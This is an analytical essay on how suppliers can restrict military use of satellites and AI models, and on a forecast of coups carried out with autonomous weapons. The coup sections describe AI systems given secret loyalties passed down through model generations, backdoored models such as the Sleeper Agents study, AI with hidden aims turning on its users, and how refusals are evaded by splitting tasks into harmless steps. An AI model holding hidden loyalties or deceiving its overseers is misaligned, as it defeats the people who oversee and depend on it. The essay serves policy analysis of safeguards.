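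Words such as "autonomous" are imprecise, so the quarrel may matter more than that statement suggests. An officer whose system picks targets and gives a human two seconds to veto them might have to ask the company's lawyers whether it counts as autonomous. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative law blog, Eastman (2026) describes Hegseth's central point as the right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Those restrictions could also affect the Pentagon indirectly, if a contractor builds Claude into its own product.

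Anthropic's case is that nobody has to sell a product for a use they think unsafe or wrong. The company knows better than its customer where its models fail. "Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government interprets the law itself, often in secret, and there is little law on autonomous weapons. The two prohibitions were in the terms from the start, so the Pentagon was asking to change them, whereas the troops near Kherson had no warning.

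A government may buy from someone else, and a company may decline to sell, so both sides can be right about much of this. They conflict over the penalty. If a state can shut a firm out of other companies' military work for refusing its terms, every supplier that refuses risks losing that business. The government's best evidence would be an operation that Anthropic's terms had obstructed. Without one, its case depends on what the restrictions might do in a future emergency, which is a legitimate worry for an army but a weaker reason to punish a supplier.

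Republican critics of SpaceX now make much the same argument as Hegseth did. Representative Mike Turner of Ohio said that nobody but the president should sit at home with a switch.

### A switch, a model and a drone

The two companies had different kinds of control, and a company that sells drones has less than either.

| | Satellite service | AI model | Attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's control after delivery | Can block a terminal, an area or a speed | Contract terms, trained refusals and the choice to withhold new versions | Almost none, unless the drone needs the maker's software or network |
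| When a refusal takes effect | Within hours or days | Slowly, if the customer already has a copy | When the stock runs out |
| Replacing the supplier | Very hard | Possible within months | Fairly easy if parts are available |

A switch is the most powerful control because it works on equipment the customer already has. SpaceX can also use it selectively: the speed limit restricted Starlink on drones but not in trenches, and the whitelist blocked Russian users while keeping Ukrainians connected. A supplier is much more likely to use a control that spares its other customers.

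A company can train an AI model to refuse certain requests, but this is less dependable. A model that refuses to plan an attack may still help if the user splits the job into harmless-looking steps, and it can't always tell a real operation from an exercise. If the customer runs the model on its own classified computers, the company may be unable to see what the model is doing or turn it off. The company then relies mainly on its contract, which restrains the customer only if the customer respects it or fears being taken to court.

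The maker of an ordinary FPV drone has no control over how it is used once it has shipped. The maker can stop further deliveries, but that gives it little power in a country with 160 other manufacturers.

### What the state can do in return

The simplest tool is money. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, has threatened to restrict funds for SpaceX systems unless the company explains the slowdown. He wrote that his committee could not fund "government systems that the government will not fully control" (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*). Congress could "ring fence" money for a project, holding it back until the company meets set conditions. It has not done this, and Himes may lack the votes. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), other members mentioned more than $700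 million in rural broadband money that SpaceX stands to receive.

Rival suppliers make such threats credible. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline to remove Claude passed on 2 September, and on 11 September it was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Replacing a leading AI model in secret military systems would therefore take about seven months, which is inconvenient but possible. Ukraine has no real alternative to Starlink, and Musk says that without it "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately". Turner wants a debate about giving the Pentagon its own satellite system, but he has not offered a bill or a date.

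So far the government has punished Anthropic, which it could replace, and spared SpaceX, which it could not. This is what one would expect from the companies' bargaining power, though it may be partly coincidence. Anthropic openly refused a demand, while SpaceX may have been obeying one, and Musk gave hundreds of millions of dollars to Republican campaigns.

The US president can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies accept and prioritize defence orders, and Hegseth reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic in February. The act would fit Starlink better, because the government would be ordering a service that already exists. Whether it could force a company to retrain a model or drop a safety limit is untested. The threat was also hard to reconcile with the later label, because a product is unlikely to be both essential to defence and too risky to use.

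Seizure is the last resort, and American law makes it difficult. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. A president acting under such a law could go further, but the usefulness of a seizure would depend on the product. An AI model is a set of files that the government could copy and run, though it would soon fall behind newer models. A satellite network needs its engineers every day and new satellites every few years, so the government would still need willing staff after seizing it.

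All these tools belong to the supplier's home government, so Ukraine could use none of them in October 2026. Its officials called Washington to ask for an explanation, and Zelensky later thanked members of Congress, the media and the president for their help. Washington would not respond to similar calls from a rebel group.

### A veto, not an army

Neither company could have used force on its own. SpaceX had no troops or weapons near Beryslav, and Musk could not have held the town or made either army advance. SpaceX could cut off one side's communications, which is a serious power in a battle, and Musk's order to do so may have saved a Russian force from encirclement. But the order mattered only because the Ukrainians depended on Starlink and were fighting a Russian army.

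Anthropic had even less power. Its refusal did not stop an operation. The company kept its models out of two uses under its own contract, but the Pentagon could still pursue those uses with other companies' models.

Vectus Global, the contractor in Haiti, is closer to a private army than Starlink or Anthropic, though it needs an American licence. A technology company would come closer to being one if it supplied the software that flies and aims an army's weapons and could update that software remotely. It could then give the weapons new instructions as well as withhold service. It would still need people to load, fuel and launch the weapons, and they would normally work for the customer.

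## The scenario of a coup carried out with autonomous weapons

Anyone who fuels, loads or launches a weapon can refuse, which limits what companies and rulers can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider in *AI-Enabled Coups* what would happen if AI did all of that work, and conclude that one person or a very small group could then seize power, even in an established democracy. This is a forecast, since nobody has attempted such a coup. They don't estimate how likely one is or say how many leaders would want to try. In the cases they find most plausible, the plotter initially wants much less than total power.

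### The argument and how much of it holds

The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. On this account, mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI would weaken this check if it surpassed the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could also control robots that fully replace soldiers. By one estimate, the largest AI company could run between one million and 10 billion copies of an AI as efficient as a human brain by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

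Armed forces would then adopt these systems widely for fear of falling behind their rivals, and a war or crisis would make them hurry. Officers might dismiss the risk of a coup as too speculative to justify delay.

Very few people could gain control of the machines in three ways. An AI system with **singular loyalty** openly puts the orders of one person or small group above the law. A system with a **secret loyalty** appears to serve its owner, such as the army, while working for someone else. **Exclusive access** means only a few people can use the most capable AI, so nobody else can match their plans or defend against them.

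Finally, the plotters would not need the whole army, though a small force is enough only if stronger ones stay out. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew the president in the 1960s, but French troops put him back in office within days.

| Premise | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
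| Rulers depend on people who can refuse | Yes, as in Bangladesh in 2024 |
| AI surpasses top experts at seizing power and can replace soldiers | Only in part: it leads in some technical fields, but no robot can fully replace a soldier |
| Armed forces widely deploy fully autonomous weapons | No: people still choose nearly all targets, even in Ukraine |
| A few people control the best AI | Only in part: companies keep new models to themselves for months, but several companies compete |
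| A small force is enough if others stand aside | Yes for human soldiers, but nobody has tried it with machines |

AI has advanced greatly since April 2025, especially in mathematics, programming and finding software flaws, which makes the hacking part of the argument more credible. Physical work has changed much less. Most of Ukraine's ground robots still need human drivers, and Machina's robot cells still need technicians.

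Competition among AI developers also makes the scenario less likely for now. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models in 2026, it could test replacements from three other companies. A government or company with exclusive access to the best AI would have no such rivals. The authors expect the number of leading developers to shrink because training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could widen the leader's advantage, and governments may merge projects for security.

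### Four ways to get an army of machines

The simplest route is **a command structure that obeys one person**, which a head of state or a senior officer could use. A president is formally the head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask for weapons that follow presidential orders. Programmers would also find it hard to define when a weapon should disobey, and generals may not trust software to make that judgement. Sheikh Hasina had no such weapons when she was ousted as Bangladesh's prime minister in August 2024. A company could hardly use this route, because no army would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed the supplier's chief executive.

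A company is better placed to use **secret loyalties**. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who gradually replaces staff with obedient AI systems, then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation passes the loyalty on until one of them designs or flies the army's weapons. The army's inspections may then miss the tampering, because it happened years earlier inside the company. A government official or a foreign spy could also plant a secret loyalty, but would need access to the company's systems.

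Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024) as part of their evidence that an AI system could be given a secret loyalty. In that study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour, but writing bad code on cue is much simpler than pursuing a person's interests for years without getting caught. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed, though they expect this to become easier when AI does most of the development and few people are watching.

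**Hacking** could work for either a head of state or a company if their AI is far better at it than everyone else's. In one of the paper's scenarios, a president keeps the best hacking tools for a small circle. When the legislature resists, the president uses them to disable some of the army's robots and take over the rest. Taking over many different systems at once may be more feasible than it sounds, because they may share the same flaws if one company's AI designed most of them. Plotters might need to control only a few machines if they could disable the others.

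The last route is **a rapid, hidden build-up of weapons**, the only one that does not require the army to have automated first. A head of state could abuse secret procurement to build a personal guard. A company would more likely grow into an industrial giant openly, then convert its factories to weapons production when the government tried to break it up. According to the paper, building an army in secret from the start would be riskier and less plausible for a chief executive.

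Present-day factories suggest that a large arsenal would be hard to build in secret. Anduril's Ohio plant took 14 months to go from announcement to production, and satellite photographs show each new hall at Alabuga. A hidden factory would also need motors and batteries from suppliers, who could notice the orders or stop deliveries, as happened to Skydio. A small arsenal is easier to hide, as Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases showed, but that attack took 18 months to prepare and did not bring down Russia's government.

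### Madison's sum for machines

James Madison set an army of at most 30,000 against a militia of nearly half a million. For machines, the equivalent sum is how many loyal people a ruler would need to hit half a million targets in a year, one for each militiaman:

**people = (targets ÷ hit rate) × people per drone ÷ sorties per person**

The table uses the Ukrainian hit rates and crew sizes from the section on automated targeting, and the assumption that each crew member takes part in 1,500 sorties a year (five a day on 300 days).

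| Case | People per drone | Hit rate | Drones needed | Crew members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilots | 3 | 15% | 3.3 million | 6,700 |
| Automated terminal guidance | 3 | 75% | 670,000 | 1,300 |
| Guidance and swarm software | 1 | 75% | 670,000 | 440 |
| Autonomous weapons, if equally accurate | 0 | 75% | 670,000 | None |

Drone production would not limit a ruler with an industry like Ukraine's. Even the number in the first row is only a third to a half of the 7 to 10 million drones Ukraine probably makes in a year. About 35 average Ukrainian firms could supply the 670,000 drones in the other rows. Those would cost about $320 million without warheads, at $475 each, the price of a simple FPV with a guidance module.

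The need for pilots would not limit the ruler for long either. With guidance and swarm software, 440 crew members could in theory defeat half a million armed citizens, which Madison thought 30,000 soldiers could not do. But they would have to find those half a million targets first. At the pace of the campaign in Haiti, roughly 100 drone strikes a month, hitting them all would take more than 400 years. Drones were cheap enough to buy many more, so the pace was probably slow because gang members were hard to find in crowded districts. A ruler might need to hit far fewer people, however. Iran's security forces cleared the streets in January 2026 by killing thousands out of a crowd of millions.

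A ruler also has to control the people who survive. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research institute RAND, compared the number of soldiers and police with the number of inhabitants in places where governments or foreign armies had tried to keep order. These are some of the cases in Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*:

| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants |
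|---|---|
| Everyday policing in the United States | 2.3 |
| US constabulary in occupied Germany, from 1945 | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland, over more than 25 years | About 20 |

Quinlivan explains that the force needed depends mainly on the size of the population and little on the number of guerrillas, because most of the work is guarding people and cutting off their support for the rebels. A better hit rate therefore does not reduce the force needed much, unless it also changes how people behave.

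Madison's largest possible army, 30,000 soldiers, was one hundredth of the population, which implies about three million people. At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people, controlling that population would take 60,000, twice Madison's army and about 136 times the 440 drone operators. Even if cameras and software let each guard watch ten times as many people, the ruler would still need 6,000 guards. On these figures, the need for guards to control a hostile population limits the ruler far more than the number of drones or pilots does.

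The figure of 20 per 1,000 is rough. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that enough troops do not guarantee success. Others later treated the figure as a requirement. In 2003 an updated calculation put the force needed to stabilize 25 million Iraqis at 500,000, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density* says the standard rests on some questionable assumptions. But only a very large error would change the result. Even at five per 1,000, the ruler would still need 15,000 people.

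Governing through fear might not reduce that number. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that, in campaigns abroad, coercing a population took more troops than trying to win it over. Myanmar's army began with roughly 6.5 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, used extensive coercion and lost much of the countryside.

Far fewer people are needed to keep control if most of the population accepts the coup. At the German rate, 6,600 police could keep order among Madison's three million, and most of them would already be in their jobs. Ten soldiers could take over Ghana because most officials and police carried on working, so the soldiers never had to subdue the whole country. A ruler with autonomous weapons could seize a capital with very few supporters, but the number of additional people needed afterwards would depend on how many resisted.

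### Objections and replies

The workforce behind a drone attack includes factory workers, mechanics and intelligence analysts, and the drone crew is only a small part of it. In response, the paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI would do physical as well as mental work, so weapons could be designed and built without people. That follows from the paper's assumptions, but no drone factory works that way in 2026.

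The need for workers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Alabuga's managers hired dependent students and foreigners, and Haiti's government hired contractors, so both reduced the risk that people would refuse orders without using robots. A ruler could also stockpile drones in advance, since unarmed protesters have no jammers that could make the drones obsolete. The need for workers therefore protects a country better against years of rule backed by machines than against the first week of a coup.

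A parliament's supporters, another branch of the armed forces or a neighbouring state could also use autonomous weapons against the plotters. Davidson and colleagues largely accept this, writing that different groups could keep each other in check if everyone had the same AI capabilities. But they argue that access is likely to become more concentrated, and that the plotters could stop rival machines from intervening. For example, a president might simply order them to stand down.

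Myanmar offers some support for both sides. The army eventually matched the rebels' drones, but it only started buying cheap ones in bulk more than two years after the first reported rebel strike. Rivals do catch up, but a coup may be over in days, so it matters whether they already have comparable weapons when it starts and whether those weapons work without the president's permission.

A harder objection is that the power to kill people is not enough to govern them, because workers can strike, officials can lose files and taxpayers can stop paying. The authors reply that AI could replace the strikers and the officials. They add that a government funded by taxes from AI companies would depend less on ordinary taxpayers, much as oil money makes some rulers less accountable.

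This reply works only if AI can run most of the economy, including manual jobs. AI in 2026 might replace many clerks, but not enough electricians, nurses or lorry drivers to break a general strike. Until it can, the plotters need a large part of the population to keep working for them. In the near term, a partial version of the scenario is more realistic: a ruler who still has the support of most of the police and civil service uses machines to replace the one army unit that refuses.

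Plotters would also have to trust the AI. An AI with hidden aims might help them take power and later take it from them. The paper accepts this possibility but still treats a coup attempt as a serious risk, because the coup could succeed before the AI turned on the plotters.

### Safeguards against a machine coup

Buying weapons from several suppliers would prevent one disloyal company from controlling enough of them to carry out a coup. The paper also recommends that the AI systems that design and fly the weapons come from different developers, because ten drone makers that all use the same AI could share the same secret loyalty. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance contests spread orders among many firms, but the number of drone makers is a poor guide to who controls the software and communications. LUCAS drones, for example, are to rely on one company's program, Hivemind, for coordination.

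Buying from several suppliers would do little to prevent a coup by a head of state, because a president would control all the weapons if every company delivered ones that obey the president.

The safeguard against a coup is to give no single commander enough autonomous weapons to carry one out. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a general who wanted to use many would have to persuade many officers. Alternatively, large groups could act only after several officials approved the order, and a court might have a veto. The first arrangement keeps an old obstacle to a coup: some officers may refuse to take part. It also gives up some of the speed and staff savings that armies want from autonomy, so there would be constant pressure to relax it in wartime.

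The United States is creating a central command for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each armed service would also have its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, a Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

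The risk from a central command depends on whether a weapon needs an order from its local officer or will also accept one directly from headquarters. Armies have always had senior commanders, and the component commands could preserve several layers of officers below them. But those layers offer little protection if headquarters can bypass the local officers.

**AI that refuses unlawful orders** is meant to restore a check that is lost when autonomous weapons replace soldiers, who can refuse such orders. Current military systems follow instructions and leave legal judgments to their human operators. Under this proposal, autonomous weapons would refuse illegal orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, and independent groups would test this in a very wide range of situations before deployment.

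Cheap drones cannot refuse an unlawful order, because software that recognizes a truck or a propane tank cannot determine who gave the order or whether parliament has approved it. The more capable system that passes orders to the drones would have to refuse, and someone who could bypass that system would also bypass the refusal.

In Bangladesh, the curfew came from Hasina, the serving prime minister, whose government normally issues such orders. To refuse to shoot people who broke it, an AI trained to follow the law would have had to judge that the shooting was illegal while officials insisted that it was not. The soldiers' reluctance had little to do with legal analysis, so a machine that applied the law as the government interpreted it might have fired when they did not.

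A simpler rule, proposed tentatively, is that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an uprising, so the decision to fire would stay with people who might refuse. Inspectors could also check this rule more easily than an AI's legal judgement. It would still have difficult cases, such as foreign fighters mixed with citizens, and whoever controlled the software updates might be able to remove it.

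An off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement could stop weapons that had gone wrong or changed sides. But a president who held the only switch could use it to disable units that opposed a coup. Control of the switch would therefore need to be divided in the same way as control of the weapons.

Companies can also write limits into their contracts. Davidson and colleagues argue that these limits last because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this argument less than a year after they published it, and Anthropic kept its terms but lost the customer. One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard unless its rivals also refuse or the law imposes the same limit on all of them.

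### The Pentagon directive and the UN talks

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It permits these weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many new systems also need approval from senior officials, though the deputy defence secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

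The directive is meant to prevent accidents and unlawful attacks, and some of its testing and security requirements would make hacking harder. It does not require several suppliers, limit how many weapons one person may command, or require weapons to be built to reject unlawful orders. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, though its objections concerned ethics, law, accountability and security rather than coups in particular.

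The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no special rule for use inside the United States. It applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and other bodies within the department, so it would govern an army drone in Ohio as well as one abroad, but not a drone that belonged to a city police force or a private company. Because it is an internal policy, the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, so it restrains officers much better than it restrains the secretary or the president.

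CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A looser directive could also loosen the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract.

The international talks produced even less. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva for five days. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

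Decisions needed consensus, so any state could block them. Supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. By 3:30 on the last morning they had dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate". The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its content or legal status.

Løvold favours a treaty and considers the result a failure. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered down and says it leaves open whether future measures would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

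Even the stronger proposal might not have protected protesters. The convention is part of the law of war. Its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but its first article still excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Rules made under it could cover a coup that turned into a civil war, but probably not weapons that fired on crowds in the first few days, unless the new agreement set a wider scope. Human rights law applies to killings of protesters, as it did in Bangladesh and Iran, but it has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons.

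In the United States, older laws matter more than either the directive or the treaty. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law against civilians. The Insurrection Act allows exceptions and lets the president decide in the first instance whether an uprising justifies sending troops. A president who invoked it to stay in power would give an order that looked lawful. Soldiers might still refuse it, but an AI trained to reject only clearly unlawful orders might well obey.
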